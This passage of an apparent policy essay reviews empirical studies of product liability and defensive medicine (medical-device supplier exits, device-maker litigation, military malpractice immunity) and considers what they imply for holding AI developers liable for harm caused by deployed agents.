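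Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others after 1990. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy materials more easily abroad, which suggests that weaker demand for implants didn't cause the drop. DuPont's own polymer patents didn't fall. Implants were a small part of its business, so leaving the market cost it little. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without deducting any harm those devices would have caused.

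They mention AI as a field where this could happen again, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the firms building on a supplier's product are small and might go bankrupt. Like DuPont, a developer whose model runs in thousands of businesses sells one general-purpose input to many industries. If claims over trading agents might cost the developer more than traders paid for the model, it could prohibit the model's use for trading and keep its other customers.

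The comparison is weaker in two respects. DuPont didn't design the implants and could do little to make them safer, whereas a developer can train its model differently. Agents also make up much more of a developer's business than implants did of DuPont's, so a developer couldn't abandon all of them. It could instead take over the deployer's job, since a developer that has to pay for harm from badly chosen permissions would prefer to choose the permissions itself. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

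Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, the companies didn't patent less, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after a lawsuit were also safer than earlier ones.

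For AI, the length of the pause may matter more than its size. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, long enough for several generations of AI models. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. A medical-device company can wait, but a developer that left a known fault in its agent for seven years would harm many more people and give each of them a stronger claim.

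### Doctors whom some patients can't sue

Medical studies can measure liability's effect on spending separately from its effect on harm. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients can't sue over careless treatment in a military hospital. Their family members can sue over treatment there, and everyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber could therefore compare active-duty patients with family members in both kinds of hospital. They also used the closure of military hospitals, which moved patients for reasons unrelated to their health.

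"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" reports suggestive evidence that doctors' immunity from malpractice suits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. In the terms of the model, the threat of lawsuits increased spending on precautions (*x*), but the probability of harm (*p*) didn't measurably fall. Some of the extra tests and treatment seem to have protected doctors from lawsuits more than they protected patients from harm.

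Liability doesn't always increase spending. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found that immunity from liability led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment in childbirth, again without measurable harm. The direction of the effect depends on which choice the doctor thinks a court is more likely to criticise.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

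The auditing studies suggest that developers would respond if strangers could sue them for lost money, but that some of the response would probably be unhelpful caution. How much of it would be useful probably depends on whether courts can recognise good precautions. That is easier with auditors, who work to detailed professional standards that courts can consult, than with developers, whose methods for making agents safe change from one model to the next. An auditor also knows each client and can examine its accounts, while a developer may never learn what a deployer connected its model to.

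That favours starting with precautions whose value is easy to judge. Delayed deletion, separate backups and spending limits are cheap compared with the losses they prevent, and a court can tell whether a company had them. Liability is a less precise way to improve a model's training, because even the developer may not know how much a given change reduces the chance of an accident.
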